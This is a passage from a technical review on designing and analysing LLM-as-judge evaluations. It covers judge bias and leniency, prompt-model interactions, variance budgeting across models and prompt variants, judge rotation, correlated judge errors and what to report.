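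The bias was typically small, averaging 0.11 points in absolute value across both tasks, and only 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3 points. For toxicity the average was 0.16, compared with 0.82 for Perspective and 1.03 for Detoxify, two widely used toxicity classifiers. Errors on individual sentences were larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in a design's average.

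Even so, changing one feature of the design could greatly alter the bias. The table shows the average change in bias when only one feature differs, with the largest change in brackets.

| Feature changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to +3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 (0.24) | 0.19 (0.93) | 0.07 (0.29) |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.13 (0.44) |
| Model | 0.08 (0.39) | 0.15 (0.53) | 0.15 (0.53) |

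The 0.93 and the 0.11 are compatible because most designs give scores close to people's ratings and a few give scores far from them. A researcher who picks a design at random will usually get one of the close ones, but a centred scale and a short prompt for toxicity may give scores far from people's ratings, and the researcher couldn't tell without collecting human ratings.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model is the main source of variation. Their figures support this for sentiment, and for toxicity once the centred scale is excluded. With all four scales included, the scale affected toxicity ratings more than the model did. Adding one bad scale to a comparison can therefore change which factor appears to matter most.

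When the ten models were ranked by how closely their ratings agreed with people's, the order changed across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale. Five models came first at least once for sentiment, and six for toxicity. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four combinations and ninth in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100.

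A model's rank had a standard deviation of about 2.2 places across designs, compared with about 2.9 if the order had been random each time. A developer choosing a judge from one of these rankings would therefore learn little about which model would do best under another design. The choice may not matter much, though, because all the judges agreed closely with one another and small differences in agreement can move a model several places. Chance may also explain some of the movement, since the rankings don't account for disagreement between repeated runs.

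### Equally accurate judges that give different scores

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested the same ten models on a separate task, marking 600 answers to difficult questions as right or wrong. They combined each model with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, which made 60 designs. The designs' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% and averaged 96.5%.

The judges differed much more in leniency, the share of their mistakes in which they accepted a wrong answer. Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. This gap of 56.1 percentage points was about twice the effect of switching from the shortest prompt to the longest. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy or leniency.

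Over its six designs, Gemini gave 3,600 verdicts and made 214 mistakes. It accepted about 208 wrong answers and rejected 6 right ones, which made the tested model's benchmark score about 5.6 percentage points too high. GPT-5.6 Terra made 158 mistakes, accepting about 65 wrong answers and rejecting 93 right ones, which made the score 0.8 points too low. The two judges' accuracy differs by only 1.5 points, but their scores for the same answers differ by 6.4 points.

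Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have scored them more leniently than it would have scored equally good answers from another company's model. If so, a correction based on this experiment would not apply to the other company's answers.

The accuracy figures probably overstate how accurate the judges are. For 553 of the 600 answers, the verdict counted as correct was the one that at least 90% of the designs had given, so a mistake that nearly all of them made would be scored as correct. The researchers chose the correct verdict for the other 47 by hand. On those 47, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

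### A prompt that suits one judge and not another

Choosing the best prompt with one model and then using it with others works only if the prompt's effect depends little on the model. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested this in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, using four open models as judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The judges gave more than a million scores from 1 to 5 to translations, summaries, answers and mathematical solutions in 27 languages.

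The study compared nine prompting strategies. Some added examples, asked for reasoning first or gave the judge a role, and others changed the language of the instructions. These strategies differ more than paraphrases do, so the results concern the choice of prompting method as well as wording. The table shows the share of score variance due to the judge, the strategy and their interaction.

| Task | Judge | Strategy | Interaction |
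|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Summaries | 0.438 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Question answering | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.247 |
| Mathematics | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.297 |
| All tasks | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.056 |

On every task, the interaction between strategy and judge was larger than the strategy's average effect, and overall it was more than four times as large. A strategy's average effect across judges is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a particular judge.

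Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32, while the two Qwen judges' averages fell by 0.20 and 0.10. For texts in Yoruba, Aya's score fell by 2.16 points. The average over the four judges rose by only 0.05 points, so a reader who saw only this average would think that the language of the instructions hardly matters.

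The judges also disagreed about which strategies produced higher scores. The average rank correlation between two judges' orderings of the strategies was 0.46 for translations involving widely used languages such as French and German, and 0.04 for those involving languages with few digital resources. For summaries, it ranged from −0.30 to 0.10, depending on the group of languages.

Higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, but agreement with human scores also depended on both the prompt and the model. On a set of translations involving African languages, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.455 with human scores when the instructions were in the language of the text, its highest among the main strategies. The same strategy gave Aya a correlation of only 0.219, while assigning it a role gave 0.404. An evaluator who chose the prompt with Gemma and then switched to Aya would have got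 just over half the correlation that the role prompt gave.

The size of the interaction is uncertain, because much of it may come from one unusual combination. Most of the texts were references written by people, and average scores for question answering were generally above 4.5, but Gemma gave the reference answers an average of only 2.29 with the plainest prompt. Its gain of 0.83 points is partly a recovery from that low starting point. Native speakers checked the translated instructions for only some of the languages, so bad translations may have contributed to Aya's losses. Mehrabi and colleagues show that a strategy may fail to transfer, but they tested only four judges, two of them from one family, which is too few to estimate how often this happens.

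### Why studies disagree about the importance of the model

The choice of model was the largest source of variation in AILuminate and in most comparisons in the experiment with 120 designs. Jo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their comparison of 16 scales, where the choice among five models explained only 2.6% of the variation in the numerical shift between scales.

One study measured how much ratings differ between models, and the other measured how much the effect of changing the scale differs between models. Suppose that, with ratings converted to a range from 0 to 1, model A gives a text 0.2 on one scale and 0.3 on another, and model B gives it 0.6 and 0.7. The models' ratings differ by 0.4 on both scales, but changing the scale raises both models' ratings by the same amount, 0.1.

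In the notation of the formula, with b now standing for the scale, model m's results on scales s and t are μ + a(m) + b(s) + c(m, s) and μ + a(m) + b(t) + c(m, t). The difference between them is

b(s) − b(t) + c(m, s) − c(m, t).

The model's own tendency, a(m), cancels out, so a model that always rates 0.4 too high has the same scale sensitivity as one that is always right. The low figure of 2.6% therefore means that changing the scale shifted the five models' ratings by similar amounts. The ratings themselves could still differ between models.

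Some findings may therefore generalise better than others. One model's average toxicity rating is a poor guide to the rating another model would give, but all five models were sensitive to every feature of the scale that Jo and colleagues changed. The results with translated instructions show that not every effect is this consistent, so researchers have to test an effect on several models to find out whether it generalises.

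Shares of variance also depend on what else varies in the study. Romanou (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in performance "for a given model". This is much higher than the figure of less than 0.5% on AILuminate, but it leaves out all the differences between models. With the illustrative variances, the general effect of the prompt is 0.02 out of 0.16, or 12.5%. In a study of one model at a time, only the prompt and the interaction remain, and together they make up 100% of the variance apart from items and chance.

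How much the prompt and the model affect scores also depends on the quality being rated. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured the originality of models' ideas and their fluency. The prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality and the model explained 41%. For fluency, the prompt explained only 4% and the model 51%. Another 34% of the variation in fluency came from running the same model again with the same prompt.

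In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same calls for several qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in the scores came from differences between the calls. The share was 13% for integrity and 4% for how specific the language was. A researcher using only one of those models would have seen integrity scores vary from call to call and could easily have mistaken all of that variation for real differences in integrity.

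### When the ranking of models changes

Researchers often use a benchmark to find out which of two models is better, rather than how good each one is. If both models get the same prompt, its general effect, b, is in both scores and cancels out of the difference between them. Only the interaction between prompt and model can change that difference, and with P prompts it adds a variance of 2V_interaction/P.

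With the illustrative interaction of 0.05 and a single prompt, that variance is 0.10, which gives a standard deviation of 0.32 points. If the interactions follow a normal distribution, a single prompt will put two models in the wrong order 38% of the time when their true gap is 0.1 points, and 17% of the time when it is 0.3. For a gap of one point, this happens less than once in 1,000 prompts. A prompt can therefore change every model's score without changing the ranking. It can also reorder models with similar scores while barely changing the average.

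The argument against ranking models with a single prompt goes back to *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024). Most benchmarks at the time had one instruction per task. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases of the instructions, checked them by hand and kept roughly 200 for each of 25 tasks. For another 14 tasks, they used human-written paraphrases. They evaluated 20 models, including four from OpenAI in a smaller test.

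Kendall's W measures how well the paraphrases of a prompt agree on the ranking of models. It is 1 when every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one paraphrase and ninth with another. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose the pair that disagreed most from the more than 15,000 possible pairs of 175 paraphrases. They also tested each paraphrase on only 100 items, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and some models would have changed places by chance. Kendall's W is better evidence than the worst pair because it uses all the paraphrases, though chance lowers it too.

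Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46 points.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that how to compare models depends on what the ranking is for. A company that will write and test its own prompt can compare each model's best result, but someone choosing a model for users who phrase requests in their own way needs each model's average across paraphrases. On a rhyming task, Falcon and Vicuna both reached an accuracy of 0.74 with their best paraphrase, the highest of any model, but averaged 0.17 and 0.15.

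These models are several generations old, and most of the scoring required an exact match with the expected answer. Hua and colleagues found much more stable rankings when a judge accepted equivalent answers, so part of the instability in the 2024 study probably came from its scoring.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, repeated the test with 23 newer models. They reworded the benchmark questions rather than the instruction, by replacing words with synonyms or changing the sentence structure. The benchmarks were MMLU, SQuAD (a reading test) and AMEGA (which asks open questions about medical cases).

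On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6, but the ranking of models hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.98 means that about 3 of the 253 pairs of models swapped order. Most of the stronger models lost between 8 and 10 points, so the gaps between them changed little.

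Part of that loss may come from the reworded questions being harder, rather than from sensitivity to wording. In an example from Kostić and colleagues, the question asks for the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, and the rewording changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Someone who had learned the theory under its usual name could reasonably hesitate. A lower score on this harder question doesn't show that the model failed to recognise an equivalent one.

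The rankings were less stable on the other two benchmarks. With synonyms, tau was 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. With new sentence structures, it was 0.87 on both, which means about 16 pairs of models switched order on each benchmark. On SQuAD, synonyms moved GPT-4.1-Nano from 8th place to 12th, and new sentence structures moved GPT-OSS-120b from 14th to 9th.

The scores behind these moves of four or five places were very close. One SQuAD measure gives credit for answers similar in meaning to the right one. On that measure, GPT-4.1-Nano originally scored 94.1 out of 100, and the next four models were 0.1 to 0.4 points behind it. After words were replaced with synonyms, all four were 0.1 to 0.5 points ahead of it.

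## How to design an evaluation with several prompts and models

One model and one prompt can't settle whether language models in general rate dialect as more toxic than standard English, and running every model with every wording would cost too much. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. State the claim, and list the models and wordings it covers.
2. Write several prompt variants and check that they ask for the same judgement.
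3. Run a pilot on a few dozen items to find misreadings of the scale.
4. Give every variant to every model, which makes the design crossed.
5. Repeat some runs with nothing changed.
6. Analyse items, models and variants as separate sources of error.
7. Report the result of each design as well as the average.

### Stating the claim

The claim determines what the researcher has to vary. To support a claim about language models in general, the researcher needs to test models from several developers. For a claim about a company's own model, testing that model is enough, but the prompts should cover the range of wordings its staff might use. If the staff always use one fixed prompt, the researcher can spend the whole budget on comments and human labels.

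The researcher should also choose the main result before seeing any ratings, because someone with results from a dozen designs can pick the most favourable. Messing estimates what a developer gains by submitting 27 versions of a model to Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. When one judge scores the answers using one prompt, the gain is about 41 points on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their wins and losses. With three judges and five prompts, the gain is about 7 points.

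### Writing variants and running a pilot

Prompt variants should measure the same quality and use the same scale, anchors and answer format. They can differ in phrasing, instruction order and layout. For example, "Rate the toxicity of this comment from 1 (not toxic) to 7 (very toxic)" can become "How toxic is this comment, from 1 (not toxic) to 7 (very toxic)?" but not "How offensive is this comment?", since a comment may offend without being toxic. A new scale or a longer rubric may be worth testing, but as a separate factor.

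Automatic checks and human readers can both catch variants that change what the prompt asks for, as the rebuilding of *JudgeSense* showed. A missed fault matters less when there are more variants. Mizrahi and colleagues, who had roughly 200 paraphrases per task, compared model rankings before and after removing faulty paraphrases, and the rank correlations averaged 0.95 or higher. In Messing's test with five prompts, a single faulty one would have dominated the results. If a fault adds 0.8 points to one variant's score, it raises the average of four variants by 0.2 points and the average of 200 by 0.004.

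The pilot should run every design on 30 to 50 items. Some of these should have an obvious correct rating, and some should appear again with the scale reversed, so that the researcher can spot a model that misreads the scale's direction. The researcher should also read every reply that contains no usable number. The researcher must drop any variant that changes the meaning or produces many such replies, but should not drop one because its results are inconvenient.

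### Dividing the budget between models and variants

The pilot also gives a first estimate of the variances. With the earlier illustrative values for models, prompts and their interaction, an average over M models and P variants has a variance of

0.09/M + 0.02/P + 0.05/(MP).

With one model and twelve variants, the variance is 0.09 + 0.0017 + 0.0042 = 0.096, so the standard error is 0.31 points. With three models and four variants, the variance is 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.0042 = 0.039, so the standard error is 0.20 points. Both designs use twelve combinations of model and variant, so they cost about the same if the models have similar prices.

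| Models × variants | Standard error for language models in general | Standard error for the tested models only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 12 × 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Testing six models with two prompt variants looks slightly better than testing three models with four, but if the two variants disagree, the researcher can't tell which is unusual. If the models' tendencies have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for three models and four variants rises from 0.20 to 0.26.

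Testing one model with twelve prompt variants is the right choice for a claim about that model, because the standard error is 0.08 points, compared with 0.13 for four variants.

Several designs need not cost more to run than one, because each can be applied to fewer items. Applying twelve designs to 1,000 comments each, half of them in dialect, produces 12,000 ratings. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group, the standard error from the choice of comments is about 0.09, and the total standard error is 0.22. With one design applied to 10,000 comments, the total standard error is 0.40.

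Real data show the same diminishing returns. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut the standard error by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, however, differences between questions made up 80% of the variance, so adding questions was the best use of the budget until all of them had been used.

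### How many variants are enough?

With three models and the illustrative variances, going from four variants to eight lowers the standard error only from 0.20 to 0.19. A researcher who wants a precise average for each model needs more variants, and the number depends on how much the score moves between them. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, estimate it as follows:

1. Choose a margin of error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. They suggest 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, and a risk of 10%.
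2. Define which changes to the prompt preserve its meaning, such as new phrasing or different answer labels.
3. Run a reference model on many random versions of the prompt (they used 100) and treat the average over all of them as the true value. For each number n, draw subsets of n versions and record how far their averages fall from that value. The required number is the smallest n for which 95% of the subsets fall within the margin.
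4. Draw that many versions at random, run every model on them, and report the median and the spread.

The required number of versions differed between benchmarks and between models, so the study gives no general figure for the saving. If 15 versions are enough and there are five models, the reference model needs 100 runs and the other four need 15 each, which makes 160 runs instead of 500. A small model can sometimes be used to find the required number for an expensive one. The number of versions that Llama 3.1 8B needed was also enough for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

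If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across versions, a rough calculation gives about 16 versions as enough. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × 2/√16, or just under 1 point. A standard deviation of 4 points requires about 62 versions. The recipe would return only about 39 in that case, because it draws its subsets from the same 100 versions that define the true value, so a subset of all 100 would have no error. If the recipe returns a large number, researchers should treat it as too low and increase the number of reference runs.

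### Predicting the combinations nobody ran

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that runs a small share of the combinations of variant and item and predicts the rest. For each model, it works like this:

1. Take a variant with the fewest results so far and pair it with one of the least-used items it has not yet had. Run the pair, and continue until the budget is spent.
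2. Fit a formula for the probability that the model answers item j correctly under variant i: 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))). Here θᵢ measures how much the variant helps, and βⱼ measures how hard the item is.
3. For each variant, average the actual results together with the predictions for the items it never had.
4. Sort the variants by their estimated scores and read off the median or any other percentile.

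With 100 variants and 100 items, there are 10,000 combinations. A budget of 200 evaluations allows two items per variant, so each variant's raw score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the variants would seem to differ greatly. The formula uses other variants' results on the same two items to separate the variant's effect from the items' difficulty.

On MMLU, the method accurately estimated score percentiles across 100 prompt variants using as many evaluations as two ordinary single-prompt runs, 98% fewer than testing every variant in full. Across three benchmarks, it needed the equivalent of two to four such runs. Estimating extreme percentiles took more data than estimating the median.

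The researchers also gave a judge, GPT-4o-mini, 100 different instructions for comparing the answers of four similar models. The ranking of the models changed under 36% of the instructions. PromptEval used about 2% of the 80,500 possible judgements to estimate how the scores varied.

The formula assumes that a variant helps or harms by the same amount on every item. Its results will be misleading if a variant helps on easy items and harms on hard ones. It also works only for answers that are either right or wrong, so ratings from 1 to 7 need an adapted version.

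When they needed only the average, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each item one paraphrase drawn at random. This takes no more computation than a normal evaluation, but it gives little information about how much scores differ between individual paraphrases.

### Rotating the judges

Having every judge score every answer multiplies the cost by the number of judges. The alternative that Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose costs no more than using one judge:

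1. Choose a fixed panel of judges.
2. Shuffle the items, so that no judge gets all the questions on one topic.
3. Give the first answer to the first judge, the second answer to the second judge, and so on, returning to the first judge after the last. If an item has several answers, carry the rotation on from one item to the next.
4. Average all the scores.

If five judges split 80 questions evenly, each judge scores 16 answers. A judge that is half a point stricter than the panel average lowers the overall score by 0.1 points, and the more lenient judges offset this.

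The benefit over random assignment follows from the variances. Let g be the variance between a model's answers to the same question, j the variance between the judges' average scores, and e the remaining variance. For the same number of judge calls, and leaving out differences between questions, the error is proportional to

- g + j + e if each answer gets a random judge
- Kg + e if all K judges score each answer
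- g + e if the judges rotate.

The second sum contains Kg because, on a fixed budget, scoring each answer K times means scoring fewer answers. For GPT-5.2's answers to MT-Bench, g was 0.076, j was 0.339 and e was 0.564. The sums are 0.98 for random assignment, 0.94 for scoring each answer K times and 0.64 for rotation, so rotation had 35% less variance than random assignment. Across the five models tested, the reduction ranged from 27% to 40%.

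Rotation also made the ranking more stable. With five scores per question, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's 51% of the time. The figure was 33% with randomly chosen judges, 27% when all five judges scored each answer and 20% with rotation. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support, a single judge's top model differed from the panel's 20% of the time, while the three methods with several judges always matched the panel's top model. These figures measure agreement with the panel, which may be wrong.

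Rotating judges reduces the effect of a judge's bias toward its own answers but doesn't remove it. On MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its own answers 0.41 points above the panel average and every other model's answers below it. In an equal rotation of five judges that included Claude, it would still give a fifth of the scores for its own answers. An equal rotation may also not be the cheapest way to reach a given precision if some judges cost much more than others.

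Rotation makes a faulty judge harder to spot because each judge scores different items. A sensible approach is to have every judge score every item in the pilot and to rotate judges only in the main study. A researcher could also rotate all twelve combinations of model and variant, but Zhu and colleagues tested only the rotation of judges.

### Which runs to repeat

Repeating runs adds little precision to an average over many items. In Messing's safety experiment, chance differences between repeats contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score. But repeats are necessary to measure how sensitive a model is to wording, because without them evaluators can mistake chance differences for effects of the prompt.

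In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested whether chance variation could look like an effect of wording by labelling identical prompts as different variants. They measured the effect of wording by how far the judge's distribution of answers under each variant was from the average distribution. With two calls per prompt, the uncorrected measure was 0.041, although the true effect was zero. A corrected measure, which uses agreement between separate calls to remove chance variation, gave −0.005.

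The correction can reverse a comparison between models. Before correction, Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3, with an effect of 0.025 compared with 0.019. After correction, Qwen3.6's effect was 0.005 and Gemma 3's was 0.018. The correction needs at least two independent calls for every combination of item and prompt it covers. In the dialect study, running 100 comments a second time under all twelve designs would take 1,200 extra calls.

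Setting the temperature to zero does not replace repeated calls. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the corrected effect of wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. If a judge picks answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, then at temperature zero it will always pick A under the first wording and never under the second. The repeated calls should therefore use the same temperature as the main study.

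### From a table of results to a conclusion

The table below uses invented numbers to show how many points higher dialect scores than standard English under each design. It assumes there are enough comments that they add negligible error.

| Model | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
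| C | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The overall average is 0.35 points. The standard way to estimate the three variances starts from mean squares:

- For models, multiply the variance of the three row averages by the number of variants, which gives 0.21.
- For variants, multiply the variance of the four column averages by the number of models, which gives 0.05.
- For the interaction, subtract the row and column effects from each cell, square what is left, add up the squares and divide by (3 − 1)(4 − 1) = 6, which gives 0.017.

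The model variance is then (0.21 − 0.017)/4 = 0.048, the prompt variance is (0.05 − 0.017)/3 = 0.011, and the interaction variance is 0.017. The standard error for language models in general is √(0.048/3 + 0.011/4 + 0.017/12) = 0.14.

Three models give only a rough idea of how much models vary, so the correct multiplier for the standard error is about 3.5, not the usual 1.96. The resulting 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.85. It includes zero, so the data do not establish that language models in general rate dialect as more toxic. Multiplying by 1.96 would give an interval from 0.07 to 0.63, which would seem to confirm the claim.

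If the researcher makes a claim only about the average of these three models, the standard error leaves out the model variance and is 0.065. With a multiplier of 3.18 for four variants, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.56. The researcher can therefore conclude that these three models, on average, rate dialect as more toxic under wordings like these. For a claim about exactly these twelve designs, the researcher only needs to resample the comments and recalculate the average.

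Ratings of the same item are not independent evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges compare 100 pairs of answers. The test statistic was 2.03, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, when the 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but fell to 1.52 when each pair was treated as one observation. In 28% of repeated samples on one topic, the result was significant only when the test counted every vote separately.

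### Which summary suits which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| Comparing models for users who write their own requests | Mean over the variants |
| Choosing a model for a product with one fixed prompt | Each model's best prompt, tested on new items |
| Guarding against harm from an unlucky wording | Worst case or a low percentile |
| Checking a research finding | Share of variants in which it holds, with its size in each |

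The best score among many prompts is partly luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing the chosen prompt on items that were not used to choose it. To reduce the number of runs, they tried all the paraphrases, about 175 per task, on 10 items, then the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the rest. For a task with 100 items, this takes 3,550 runs instead of 17,500. When the model is a judge, the best prompt is the one whose ratings agree most closely with people's, not the one that produces the highest ratings.

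For a platform with many uses, Mizrahi and colleagues combine the best score and the mean:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − mean)).

For Falcon on the rhyming task, this gives 0.74 × (1 − (0.74 − 0.17)) = 0.32. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses this score alongside the minimum, maximum and average, so readers can pick the figure that fits their purpose.

A model's score on its worst prompt can be far below its average. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), the performance of Llama 2 70B varied by 45 percentage points across equivalent rewordings of users' requests, with a low of 9.38%. The researchers found no reliable way to predict which wording would be worst. Adding variants can lower the minimum but never raise it, so minimums are comparable between models only if all the models were tested on the same variants. Maia Polo and colleagues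 suggest using the 5th percentile for products whose users know little about writing prompts.

A finding that holds in all twelve wordings tested may still fail in others. If it failed in 22% of all suitable wordings, twelve randomly chosen ones would all support it about 5% of the time. Twelve successes are therefore evidence against frequent failure, but the finding could still fail occasionally.

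### Errors that averaging leaves in place

If every judge on a panel scores long answers half a point too high, the panel's average for those answers is also half a point too high. Adding judges that share this bias makes the average look more certain but doesn't remove the error.

Judges share many of their errors. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

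n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges built from five open models, so the ten were worth 10/2.85, or about 3.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.2. Five of them already provided 90% of that, and no number of judges with the same correlation could exceed 2.6.

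Kohli's panel answered 72.0% of one set of language questions correctly, and its best member answered 71.8%. On another set, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges of the same quality. People disagree on many of the questions, and some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

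Models from the same company are not independent, and choosing models from different companies may not help much. Among the strongest judges Hossain and colleagues tested, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between these judges and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the most accurate panel on that benchmark contained only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and its accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. These correlations describe errors on single items, so they can't go directly into the formula for average ratings, but they suggest that three strong models are not equivalent to three independent samples.

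Agreement among judges can't reveal a bias they all share, because judges that all reward quality and judges that all reward length can produce the same pattern of scores. Shin and Sala (*VoirDire*, 2026) prove this for a simple model of judging and propose a test. The same judges score each answer twice, once as written and once with only a surface feature changed, such as its length or formatting. If every judge gives higher scores after bullet points are added, the judges share a bias toward bullet points.

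The method then gives less weight to combinations of scores that shift with such changes. Compared with the best existing way of combining judges on each dataset, it reduced the average error by up to 26.8% and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points. On one of the 12 datasets, an older method was slightly better. The test depends on rewrites that leave quality unchanged, which is harder to guarantee for length than for formatting.

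### Checking a single judge with item response theory

A company that uses only one judge can still check whether that judge is stable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that test designers use to separate the difficulty of exam questions from the ability of students.

The judge rates the same items with its usual prompt and with three light edits, which add typing errors, line breaks or a few synonyms. The researchers then fit the formula

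P(rating ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here θ is the item's quality, which is the same for all four prompts. Each prompt has its own α, how sharply it separates good items from bad ones, and its own βₖ, the quality an item needs for a rating of k.

The researchers then check the judge's consistency and reliability. For consistency, they measure how much estimated quality varies among items with the same rating under each of the four prompts. The standard deviation of these four measurements should be below 10% of their mean. For reliability, at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality should reflect differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. The researchers compare a judge with people only if it passes both checks.

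None of the seven judges passed on every criterion. For summaries, GPT-4o passed on relevance, consistency and fluency but not on coherence, where its consistency figure was 29%. This fits *JudgeSense*, which found that rewording had a large effect on coherence. For images, every judge passed the reliability check and failed the consistency check.

Knowing which check failed can help evaluators decide what to change. More detailed instructions lowered GPT-4o's consistency figure for the naturalness of conversations from 28% to 10%, and asking for reasons lowered it to 1%. Asking for reasons raised GPT-4o-mini's figure from 21% to 47%, so evaluators need to test each change separately. When reliability is low, a different scale may help. Moving from a three-point scale to a five-point scale raised GPT-4o's reliability for naturalness from 0.57 to 0.95, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent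 further gain.

A judge can pass both checks and still be wrong, for example if it always rewards length or always reads the scale backwards. The main comparisons with people use the spread and distribution of the quality estimates, which could also match by coincidence. Researchers should add an item-by-item correlation with human ratings. This correlation was close to zero for the image tasks.

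### What to report

Readers need to know which sources of error an interval includes. The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, include only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. They do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

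A report should include:

- the claim, and the exact version and settings of every model
- the full text of every prompt, including the variants dropped after the pilot and the reasons
- the scale, its anchors, its direction and any conversion to another range
- the rule for extracting the rating, and the number of refusals and unreadable replies in each design
- the result and number of items for each design, and the repeat agreement
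- the summary chosen, whether the choice came before the results, and the sources of error in the interval.
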